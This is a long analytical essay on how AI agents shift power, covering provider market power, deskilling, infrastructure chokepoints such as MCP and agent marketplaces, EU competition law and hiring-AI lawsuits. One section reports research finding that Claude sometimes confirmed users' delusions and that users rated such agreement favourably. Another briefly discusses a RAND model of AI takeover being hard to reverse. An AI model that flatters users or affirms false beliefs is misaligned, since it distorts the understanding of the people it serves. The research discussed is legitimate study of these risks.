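Companies that buy AI models seem to have good alternatives. Demirer and colleagues found that prices are falling steeply, so a customer who is content with last year's capability can usually get it for less this year. That makes it hard for a provider to keep charging the same price for that capability.

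But falling prices don't show that providers charge close to their costs. If a task's price falls from $10 to $4 while the cost of running it falls from $8 to $1, the provider's margin grows from $2 to $3. A wide margin doesn't prove market power either. Shahidi and colleagues point out that training a model has high fixed costs, while operating an agent has mostly variable ones, so a company that trains its own models has to earn more than its running costs to stay in business. The price users pay may also not reflect the provider's power over other businesses. For example, a free shopping assistant can give its provider a great deal of power over the shops that need its recommendations.

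Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by months rather than years. Suppose a closed model saves a customer $100, and an open model that matches the best closed model of six months ago saves her $90 but costs her $4 to run. The open model is worth $86 to her, so the closed model's provider can charge at most $14 plus her switching costs. The provider also has to keep improving its model to stay ahead. Nobody can withdraw an open model once the customer has downloaded it, so it is a safer alternative than another company's service.

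A short delay can still matter a lot for some work. A company that looks for security holes before attackers find them may pay a lot for a six-month lead. A model is also only one part of an agent. According to Shahidi and colleagues, providers can gain an advantage from proprietary data and from refining how they use a model, even when everyone has access to the model itself. They think it is an open question whether successful agent providers will need to build their own models. If providers do, the market for agents will probably be as concentrated as the market for models.

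Revenue at the leading providers has been rising fast. This shows that customers find the products worth paying for, but it is weak evidence about whether they could leave. If a provider goes from one million customers who pay $20 each to ten million who pay $5, its revenue rises from $20 million to $50 million even though its price has fallen. A provider that raised its prices or worsened its terms and lost hardly any customers would be better evidence of market power.

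These trends make it unlikely that any one company has much power over customers who buy models and can test several of them. They are weaker evidence that a company lacks power over a shopper whose assistant has her passwords and a year's record of her preferences.

### Can using an agent destroy the alternatives?

The customer in the bargaining example may forget how to do the work herself, which would worsen one of the alternatives that the example treats as fixed. Suppose that after two years with an agent, doing the task by hand would cost her $30 more than it used to. The agent would then save her $130 instead of $100, even though it hasn't improved.

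If the rival is still there, its agent would now save her $125, and her provider can charge no more than before:

130 − (125 − 15) = $20

Without the rival, the limit rises from $100 to $130. Losing the skill therefore makes her more dependent on agents in general, but it gives a particular provider more power only if she can't easily switch to another. Losing the skill might also make switching harder. An employer whose recruiters have stopped reading CVs can't easily tell whether another vendor's agent would choose better people.

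The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma was 8.1 percentage points higher with the software. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

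The study covered four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations beforehand (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

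The study wasn't randomised, and the later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the difference, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or other changes over time could still explain it. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

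A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
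|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. The experienced doctors got no clear benefit from the software, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. The trial also had weaknesses. Doctors estimated polyp size by eye, some inexperienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase, and others may have improved through practice.

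The doctors in the Polish study were still using AI on other days, while those in the Norwegian study had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone. If so, a hospital would have a problem on a day when the software failed but could recover if it cancelled the contract, so the doctors' dependence would give the supplier little lasting power.

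Other professions provide some evidence of longer-lasting effects. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites research in which auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software were worse at audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. In another study it describes, students wrote better feedback with AI help but did significantly worse when they lost it, so they may never have acquired the skill. Buijsman and colleagues don't think every loss of skill is harmful. A programmer who forgets how to write some kinds of code may be better off if she produces better programs with an assistant. The loss matters more when people have to work without the agent or check its decisions.

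One person's reliance on an agent can also leave other people with fewer alternatives to it. A mechanic who asks an agent about a strange engine fault, instead of working it out, has nothing to post on the forum where other mechanics look for help. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society in which good decisions require both shared general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. In the model, agents reduce people's incentive to learn, so people put less effort into the learning that sustains the shared knowledge.

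Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the model, explains that moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. There may also be a tipping point beyond which shared knowledge collapses. This is a theoretical result from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, so it shows how a collapse could happen but isn't evidence that one has begun. If it did happen, even mechanics who never used an agent would lose the forum, and competition between providers wouldn't bring it back.

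### Dependence in real conversations

People may also come to rely on an AI system for judgments about their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. *Who's in Charge?* defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or that their value judgments or actions don't reflect their own values. Because researchers usually can't see someone's values in a conversation, the paper mainly measures the potential for disempowerment.

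One Claude model screened the conversations and a more capable one rated them. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of a user's beliefs, for instance when Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it.

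Because these events are so rare, small errors by the rating model matter a lot. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they would have missed most regrets that came later. They don't offer the rates as precise estimates, and users of other companies' assistants may behave differently.

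The study is better evidence of what dependence looks like than of whether Claude caused it. In conversations with moderate or severe reliance, most users had some human support but felt that it had gaps, and about a quarter had no working support from other people. Using Claude may have led some of them to neglect their friends. Others may have turned to Claude because they had nobody else, in which case it gave them an alternative rather than taking one away. The study looked at single conversations, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

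Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. But the ratings suggest that competition may not protect users. If people like an assistant that tells them they are right, a rival has reason to offer more of the same, and users would not want to leave even though they could.

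### When agents join the decision

People in an organisation can lose influence without anyone becoming less skilled. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome when they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

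Suppose a hiring committee of five people decides by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five. The employer then gives some of the seats to agents:

| Committee | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | Of agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, two agents | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two people, three agents | 0 | 9 | 1 |

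A minimal coalition has three members in every row, so its size alone would reveal no change. The change is in who those members can be. People in the second committee can outvote the agents only if all three agree, and people in the third can't outvote them at all.

Moon and Boudreaux use "disenfranchisement" for humans losing seats and "enfranchisement" for AI gaining them. They also describe agenda control, in which an AI system determines which options people see. Agenda control is closer to what employers do now. If an agent reduces 400 applications to ten and five people vote on those ten, the committee is entirely human, but it never considers the other 390 applicants.

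In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives reasons why people might be unable to reverse that outcome. AI systems would have to agree to give up control, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems could be costly and complex. The first reason doesn't apply to today's agents, because an employer can switch its agent off. The other two are forms of the lost skills and switching costs that affect an individual customer.

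A formal model can't show how close any real organisation is to this state. Counting people and agents also leaves out who controls the agents. If the three agents on the last committee all run on one company's model, a change to that model could change every vote they cast, but an employer that can overrule or remove them still has the final say. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decisions and keep the expertise to do so. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, although a falling rate could just mean that the recommendations have improved.

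### When people become replaceable

An agent can weaken someone's bargaining position even if they never use it. Suppose a recruiter's work is worth $90,000 a year to her employer. If she left, the employer would hire an outside firm and have $20,000 of value left after paying it, so she can ask for up to $70,000. Then the employer finds an agent that would leave it with $50,000 after paying for the agent. She can now ask for at most $40,000, although her work is as good as before. If another job would pay her $45,000, she will leave or the employer will let her go.

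The opposite can happen if the agent is much more useful with her than without her. If she and the agent together produce $150,000 a year and the agent alone still produces $50,000, she can ask for up to $100,000. The most she can ask for depends on how much the employer would lose if she left, not on how many of her tasks the agent can do.

Agents could weaken workers' collective power even more than their individual power. In Emerson's theory, a coalition gains power by removing the stronger side's alternatives. Recruiters do this when they strike together, because their colleagues can't cover for them. But if an agent can keep screening job applicants, the employer has an alternative again.

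Most of the power that the recruiter loses goes to her employer, at least at first. But once the employer has dismissed its recruiters, its alternative to the agent is worse. If no rival vendor is available, the provider can then charge more, so the employer may gain power over its staff and later lose some to the provider.

Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument Sharma and colleagues summarise, fear this kind of replacement across a whole society. They expect that as AI displaces people from work and from making culture, people will lose the ability to keep the economy and other institutions in line with human values. This prediction depends partly on how much of people's influence comes from being needed. A citizen who loses her job keeps her vote and her legal rights, but she can no longer put pressure on anyone by refusing to work.

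Agents can also improve a weak party's position. Shahidi and colleagues observe that a family may buy a home once in a decade from someone who deals in property every day. An agent that draws on millions of past sales could give the family much of the seller's experience. It could also find houses they would have missed, which would help them even if every other buyer had an agent too. A job applicant gains less from an agent that improves her CV, because her advantage over the other 399 applicants for a single post disappears once they use one too.

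## What power comes from being infrastructure?

A shoe shop may never use an AI agent itself, but if half its customers order through one company's agent, the shop has to meet that company's conditions or lose those orders. The company has power over the shop because its agent connects the shop to those customers.

A service is infrastructure if many different activities run through it and people have to use it to reach one another. *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* (2018) is concerned with "arbitrary and unaccountable control" over services that much economic and social activity depends on, such as water, finance and internet access. By this definition, a screening agent that only one employer uses isn't infrastructure, however much work it saves. An assistant through which people book doctors, order food and pay bills could become infrastructure, because doctors and restaurants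 would need it to reach patients and customers.

### How a hub gets its power

In *Regulating Informational Infrastructure*, Rahman (2018) identifies three types of power that internet platforms have as infrastructure. A company has transmission power if it controls how goods or information travel, gatekeeping power if it controls the entrance to something it doesn't otherwise run, and scoring power if other people act on its ratings. The provider of a shopping agent could have all three, since it passes orders to shops, decides which shops the agent may contact, and ranks them. Rahman thinks such power is easy to overlook because platforms often appear decentralised.

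*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains that networks tend to form hubs because new members prefer to connect where many others are already connected, and because a central organisation makes each exchange cheaper. Suppose 100 companies make shopping agents and 1,000 shops want to sell through them. Connecting every agent directly to every shop takes 100,000 connections, while connecting them all to one hub takes 1,100. Nobody has to force the shops to join, but once they have, a shop that leaves on its own loses all 100 agents. A better hub would have to persuade many shops and agents to move at about the same time.

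Whoever controls a hub can cut people off from it or penalise their use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. They may also be able to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers. The United States and its allies can demand information from SWIFT and have it exclude a country's banks.

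Power over a hub differs from the power of a country with a large market, which can only refuse access to its own customers. Losing access to a hub damages a bank's dealings with everybody else who uses it. Farrell and Newman write about states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea to cover any "actor" who exploits a position in a network. A company that owns a hub can use it this way without legal authority over anybody else's business. If the company is American, though, the American government may be able to use the hub too.

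A central position isn't always enough to give power. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could get information from internet companies but lacked the domestic institutions to make those companies cut other countries off. They also don't expect such power to arise where many suppliers sell a commodity and don't need a shared network to sell it.

### Marketplaces, payments and protocols

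OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft run directories of outside services that their assistants or their customers' agents can use. Business Standard compares these directories to the early app stores. For example, a hotel-booking company can submit a plugin to OpenAI, and if OpenAI approves it, ChatGPT users can find it and book rooms through it.

Most of these connections increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. It specifies how an agent connects to outside tools and data, so a developer can build one connection that works with many companies' assistants. Google's Agent2Agent standard lets agents communicate with one another.

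Payment companies are building their own infrastructure for agents. Mastercard issues tokens that identify trusted agents, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants distinguish a shopper's agent from a malicious bot. Stripe's tokens let an agent pay without receiving the customer's card details, and can limit the payment to one seller, a set amount and a set period.

| Layer | Example | What the people who run it can decide | Ways round it |
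|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | ChatGPT's directory | Which services users and their agents can find | Another company's directory, or one that a community runs |
| Payment and identity | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agents merchants can recognise as legitimate | Another payment network, or an open protocol such as x402 |
| Connection standard | MCP | What counts as a tool, and how an agent gets permission to use data | A connection built for one agent, or another standard |

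Marketplaces fit the chokepoint model best. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) point out in *Agentic AI* that providers host most agents and decide which MCP servers (the programs that offer tools to an agent) those agents may call. Following the MCP standard doesn't guarantee a server a listing. Anthropic said in late 2025 that its directory had more than 75 connectors, while Business Standard cites industry estimates of more than 10,000 public MCP servers. Many of those servers are probably experiments that no one would want listed, but the gap shows how selective a provider can be among servers that follow the standard.

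MCP is a set of rules and carries no traffic. Its maintainers can't cut off a particular shop, because an agent's host contacts the shop's server without going through them. However, they can affect every shop at once by changing what the standard requires. None of Rahman's three types quite describes this power.

### Worse terms and the power to make rules

A marketplace has market power if it can raise its commission on a $100 pair of shoes from $5 to $12 and keep nearly all its shops. Institutional power is the ability to decide who gets a listing, what counts as valid and what happens by default. For instance, an identity scheme for shopping agents must define a legitimate agent. If the definition required a costly yearly audit, every shop that used the scheme would treat an agent that a student built on her own laptop as a suspicious bot, even if the scheme charged the shops nothing.

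Either kind of power can exist without the other. Five marketplaces might compete hard on commission but copy one another's listing rule, so a shop that failed the rule would gain nothing from their competition. A non-profit foundation that charges no one for its standard can still have a lot of institutional power.

Simons and Ghosh (2020) argue in *Utilities for Democracy* that Facebook's and Google's algorithms have become infrastructure, and that controlling them brings economic power over advertising as well as social and political power over public debate. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) treat algorithms as institutions in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* because they supply rules that structure how people interact and influence who gets what. They add that an agent can also act under the rules it supplies. A travel company's agent might rank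 hotels by a rule the company wrote and then book the top-ranked one, so a hotel that objects to the booking may have to challenge the rule as well.

### What happened to earlier software agents

Gamba and colleagues looked for precedents in four older technologies that acted for their users: ad blockers, recommender systems (which choose the posts or products people see), robo-advisors (which invest people's savings automatically) and spam filters. They used published research to write a history of each, and asked who decided what the software could run on, what it could know and what it would aim for. They deliberately chose technologies with different outcomes, from lasting community control to none.

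Google's change to how ad blockers work in its Chrome browser is the clearest example of a technical change with political effects. Ad blockers relied on lists of advertising addresses and cancelled any request a web page made to an address on the list. Volunteers wrote the best-known list, EasyList, which anyone could read, suggest changes to, or copy to start another. In 2019 Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of requirements for browser extensions. Extensions now have to give Chrome their blocking rules in advance, Chrome applies them, and Google limits how many rules they can use.

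Google didn't ban ad blockers, and it gave security and speed as its reasons for the change. Both reasons had some merit, because the old extension system gave malicious extensions the same broad access as legitimate ones, and about 90% of EasyList's blocking rules went unused in typical browsing. But Google also sells advertising, so it was deciding how well its users could block its own ads.

Developers disagree about how much worse ad blocking became in Chrome. Firefox kept the old system, and the blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there with the same volunteers' lists. This is good evidence that the browser's rules caused the difference. A user can switch to Firefox, but Google's rules still apply to everyone who stays with Chrome.

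Spam filtering began with volunteers too. In the 1990s, groups such as Spamhaus and SpamCop compiled lists of addresses that sent spam, and anyone who ran a mail server could use them. The lists sometimes blocked innocent senders, but their criteria were fairly open, and a blocked sender could ask for removal and argue the case in public. Spammers then began sending mail from large networks of hijacked computers. Big email providers responded with machine-learning filters trained on huge numbers of messages, which the volunteers didn't have.

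Far less spam now reaches people's inboxes. But if a small firm's invoices keep landing in customers' spam folders, the firm may never learn why. M3AAWG, the main industry forum for delivery standards, restricts its membership and meets in private. Gamba and colleagues conclude that the email service got better for individuals while the organised capacity to contest its rules collapsed.

These histories suggest that people need three things to contest such rules together: the ability to observe what they need from outside without the platform's help, infrastructure that the platform doesn't control, and a formal way to challenge decisions. Recommender systems never met any of these conditions, because platforms ran them on private data from the beginning. EU rules forced robo-advisor companies to reveal how they profiled investors, but the companies kept a lot of discretion over questionnaires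 and default portfolios. Those defaults can affect what investors hold. At one platform, investors who had previously held only shares stayed at the default of 50% shares.

### Other explanations

Gamba and colleagues consider several rival explanations. Better filters may have won an arms race against spammers, and Google may have changed Chrome for security. Users may have chosen the products they liked best, or companies may have captured their regulators. They accept that each explanation could account for a particular moment, but think none explains why organised challenge survived in some cases and not in others. They reject the user-preference explanation for recommender systems, arguing that users never had a choice between meaningfully different systems.

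For spam, the arms race still seems to explain most of what happened. The new filters needed data that volunteers couldn't get, and open criteria would have helped spammers as well as small firms. The arms race explains less well why the forum that sets delivery standards has to exclude most of the senders it affects. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that their cases don't settle whether improving people's inboxes required the loss of organised challenge.

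The study also has limits as evidence for a general pattern. Its three conditions come from the same four histories that illustrate them, so they need testing on other technologies. The study also doesn't quantify the capacity to contest rules. Gamba and colleagues say they would have to revise their account if people had easily recovered that capacity after losing it in several ways at once, or had kept it without the three conditions.

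### Who governs the Model Context Protocol?

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. Anyone can propose a change to the standard, and the project publishes its decisions and the discussions behind them. But a governing board controls the Agentic AI Foundation's strategic investments, budget and membership criteria. According to Gamba and colleagues, the board consists of the foundation's highest-paying members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. User organisations have no formal standing, and someone harmed by a change has no procedure for challenging it.

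Gamba and colleagues see a parallel with the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry body that Google co-founded and whose standards Chrome enforces. They also worry that MCP got its industry board without first being governed by its community, whereas EasyList ran for five years before an ad-blocking company made a paid arrangement with advertisers.

They also say that membership tiers determine what happens to proposed changes. Their evidence doesn't go that far, because the powers they list for the board concern money and membership, not technical proposals. A weaker version of their concern is more convincing. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between everyday rules, the procedures for changing those rules, and the constitutional rules about who has authority over the procedures. Control of membership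 belongs to the constitutional level. Even if the board never votes on a technical proposal, it can influence for years who takes part in the foundation and who gets its money.

Other standards bodies give users more weight, at least in their written guidance. The Internet Architecture Board tells protocol designers to favour end users when interests conflict, and the World Wide Web Consortium's design principles rank users above the people who write web pages. A similar principle for MCP would help shoppers and recruiters, who use agents. It would do less for the shops and job applicants those agents deal with, so they would need standing of their own.

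### Can open protocols keep the layer replaceable?

The main argument against these worries is that no one has to stay with MCP. Its licence lets anyone use it, and people can run their own agents and servers without asking the foundation. Card networks and x402, an open payment protocol that came from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, offer rival ways to pay, and communities run their own directories. In their foreword to Rodriguez's *The Salesforce of agents won't be Salesforce*, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss argue that functions such as identity and payment limits should begin as open standards, with companies then competing on products built on them. They think there is still time because companies' defaults aren't yet fixed.

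Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, calls the internet's basic protocols an escape hatch because they let people publish and organise outside the big platforms. But he also says that monopolies captured much of what people built on those protocols. Email is probably the closest comparison. Its open protocol still lets anyone run a mail server, but a sender who wants to reach most people has to satisfy the filters of a few large providers. An open agent protocol could likewise leave a few companies in control of whom agents contact.

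A rival protocol also needs users. Suppose a shop could earn an extra $400 a year from agents that use only a new protocol. If supporting it costs $1,000 a year, the shop won't adopt it, even though the licence is free. If coding agents reduce that cost to $200, it will. Falling software costs may therefore do more than open licences to keep protocols replaceable. But they don't help a shop that a marketplace refuses to list, because the shop still needs the marketplace's permission to connect to its agents.

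### When must an owner let others in?

Under the essential-facilities doctrine, EU competition law sometimes requires a dominant company to share what it has built. The usual test comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU Court of Justice held that a refusal is abusive only if it would probably eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The publisher was unlikely to meet that test because it could sell its papers through shops or send them by post.

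In February 2025 the court made access to some digital platforms easier to obtain, in *Alphabet and Others* (C-233/23). The energy company Enel had an app for finding and booking charging points, and Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The court held that access need not be indispensable if a dominant company developed its platform with a view to letting other businesses use it. It may be enough that access makes the app more attractive to consumers, provided the refusal could harm competition.

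The owner can still refuse access if it would be technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity. If the only obstacle is a missing template for that kind of app, the owner must normally create one within a reasonable time and may charge an appropriate amount.

An agent marketplace looks like the kind of platform the court had in mind, because its owner built it for outside services. A hotel-booking company that the owner refused to list might have a case without proving that it couldn't survive elsewhere. It would still have to show that the owner was dominant, which is difficult while four large companies run rival directories. The ruling would probably be less help to the shopping agents that Amazon blocks, since Amazon opened its store to sellers and shoppers but not to other companies' agents.

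So far, European regulators have mostly treated AI assistants as services seeking access to other companies' platforms. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let competitors' assistants back onto WhatsApp for free while the Commission investigated Meta's restrictions. Business Standard notes that the Commission acted under ordinary competition law. The order may help a new assistant find users, but it gives no rights to a shop that the assistant leaves out.

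### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties in advance on large companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers, so it doesn't require a case about each refusal. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* describes these companies as gateways between businesses and consumers that can become bottlenecks. The law aims for markets that are fair and, in the economists' sense, contestable.

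Under the DMA, a company is a gatekeeper only for services that the Commission designates from categories set in the law. Goehsl (2026), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, argues that AI agents fit none of these categories. He suggests either defining the covered services in general terms or letting the Commission add new ones. Another reading is possible, because the categories already include virtual assistants, which the law defines broadly as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services. That definition arguably covers an agent that books a table.

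Article 5(8) of the EU's Digital Markets Act stops a gatekeeper from making people sign up for one designated service before they can use another. Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act* reports Ayşe Gizem Yaşar and coauthors' argument that this rule may not stop Google from tying its Gemini model to its other products until generative AI has its own category under the Act.

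The Commission seems to be considering designating AI assistants as gatekeepers. Crofts (2026), in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation*, reported in June that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were giving the Commission user numbers for their assistants. In its April review of the DMA, the Commission had found the law fit for purpose but said AI needed closer attention. According to Business Standard, AI assistants were still not a separate category under the DMA by July.

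High user numbers don't guarantee designation either. In February the European Commission decided that Apple Ads and Apple Maps were not important gateways, although Apple had notified both under the DMA (European Commission, 2026). An assistant with a hundred million users might also escape designation if few businesses relied on it to reach customers.

The DMA already affects agents indirectly. In January 2026 the Commission began two proceedings to specify how Google must open Android's AI features to rival services and share search data with competitors. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026) argues that this approach makes AI less secure. A Commission official, Wezembeek, called the security objection a "non-argument", according to MLex, because the law lets companies take the steps they need to protect their systems and users. She is right about what the law permits,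 but a gatekeeper and its rivals will still disagree about which protective steps are necessary.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who use its search function at 159.1 million. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* gives January 2027 as the deadline for OpenAI to comply with duties that include risk assessments, independent audits and data access for approved researchers. These duties will help outsiders examine ChatGPT's search, but they don't oblige OpenAI to include a particular shop in its directory.

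de Streel (2026), in *EU Big Tech Laws*, considers whether the two laws amount to a kind of public-utility regulation, and says that their goal is to diffuse the power of the largest technology companies and govern it better. Diffusing power reduces people's dependence on one company, while governing it makes its use less arbitrary. For AI agents, the EU has made more progress with governing than with diffusing.

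### Does open infrastructure still have power?

Even a marketplace with open rules, outside auditors and an independent appeals panel would have power over its shops. Suppose it mistakenly removes a shoe shop that earns $500 a week there, and the panel restores the listing after three weeks. The shop has lost $1,500 and still needs the marketplace as much as before. A right to appeal mistakes also would not help the shop if the marketplace introduced a rule that every shop must accept returns for sixty days.

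Openness may not reveal how much choice the owner had. Gamba and colleagues observe that Google's documentation accurately describes what Chrome extensions can do without showing that Google could have designed the rules differently. When regulators open up one decision, companies can move their discretion to a more detailed level, as the robo-advisors did with their questionnaires. Törnberg warns that an appeal can repeat the original bias unless the reviewer is independent, and that powerful participants may capture the safeguards. He proposes principles for populations of AI agents without testing them, but both problems are familiar from human institutions.

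Safeguards can still limit how the remaining power is used. A household usually can't choose its water company, and building a second set of pipes would waste money. That dependence is easier to accept if a regulator limits the price, the company has to serve everyone and someone outside the company hears complaints. A protocol is like the pipes, because having five incompatible protocols would lose much of the saving that made a common one attractive. So it makes sense to give shops and other people affected by a standard like MCP notice of a change and a formal right to oppose it before it takes effect. Directories are easier to duplicate, and a shop can appear in several at once, so competition could do more to limit their power if shoppers were willing to use more than one.

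## What do the four tests show when applied together?

Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's software have turned him down about a hundred times. In 2023 Mobley, who is black, over forty and disabled, sued Workday for discrimination, though it was the employers who rejected him. In January 2026 two other applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring-software company, for allegedly scoring them in secret. Either suit could give applicants more control, but neither would give them all four powers of inspection, challenge, bypass and replacement.

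### Challenging the vendor's rule

Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, has let most of Mobley's case go forward. In 2024 she allowed his argument that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning someone who legally acts for them. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Such claims challenge practices that disadvantage older people more, even if nobody intended that. The court refused Workday an immediate appeal on this point (Morse, *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*, 2026). In June Lin also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, because the plaintiffs had plausibly tied the case to California by alleging that Workday designs and runs its screening tools there (Maatman,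 Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

These claims would mainly strengthen people's power to challenge decisions. An ordinary appeal may cover only whether the agent followed its rule, but a disparate-impact claim disputes the rule itself. One plaintiff alleges that Workday's tools penalise gaps in work history, which often come from medical leave, and so discriminate against disabled people. The mother who took a year off would have to argue sex discrimination instead, but she could bring her claim against the vendor as well as the employer. Her case against the vendor would probably be weaker if the software only applied a cut-off that the employer had set. Epstein Becker Green thinks the legal risk lies with tools that score, rank or filter people by more than an employer's fixed criteria.

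Workday says its tools make no hiring decisions. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," a spokesperson says in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Judge Lin to bar the plaintiffs from suing on behalf of potentially millions of applicants, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

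To belong to that group, a person must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened her. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for most of the 15,000. It may be right, but an applicant who received a two-line rejection cannot tell which features the employer had switched on. She could lose her chance to challenge the tool because she couldn't inspect the decision.

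Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This doesn't show how often each result occurred. Older applicants might, for example, get interviews from 10% of the employers without the feature and 3% of those with it. Most applications would fail either way, but if the employers were otherwise alike, the feature would cause these applicants to lose seven interviews per hundred applications. Someone would then have to compare older applicants' results with those of younger applicants, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include ages.

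Lawsuits can make some records available, though mostly to lawyers. In May a magistrate judge held that Workday may keep confidential the bias tests it prepared at its lawyers' direction, but not the underlying facts about how the tools performed. Other applicants may not reach the point of obtaining records. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions in which employers could win without the court deciding whether they had used AI.

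### A right to see the score

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing Eightfold, which they say collected data about them from social media and elsewhere and rated applicants from zero to five on their likelihood of success. They don't claim that its software is biased. According to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*, they also allege that the system filtered out people with low scores before anyone read their applications. The system also allegedly labelled people as a "team player" or an "introvert," according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses only data that candidates share or its customers provide.

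The suit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers reports about job applicants. National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026) explains that if the Act applies, Eightfold may have to let applicants see and correct their information before an employer acts on it. Employers also have duties, such as getting an applicant's permission, which they already follow for background checks. But Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* points out that those checks usually come after a conditional job offer, weeks after a score has eliminated most of the applicants.

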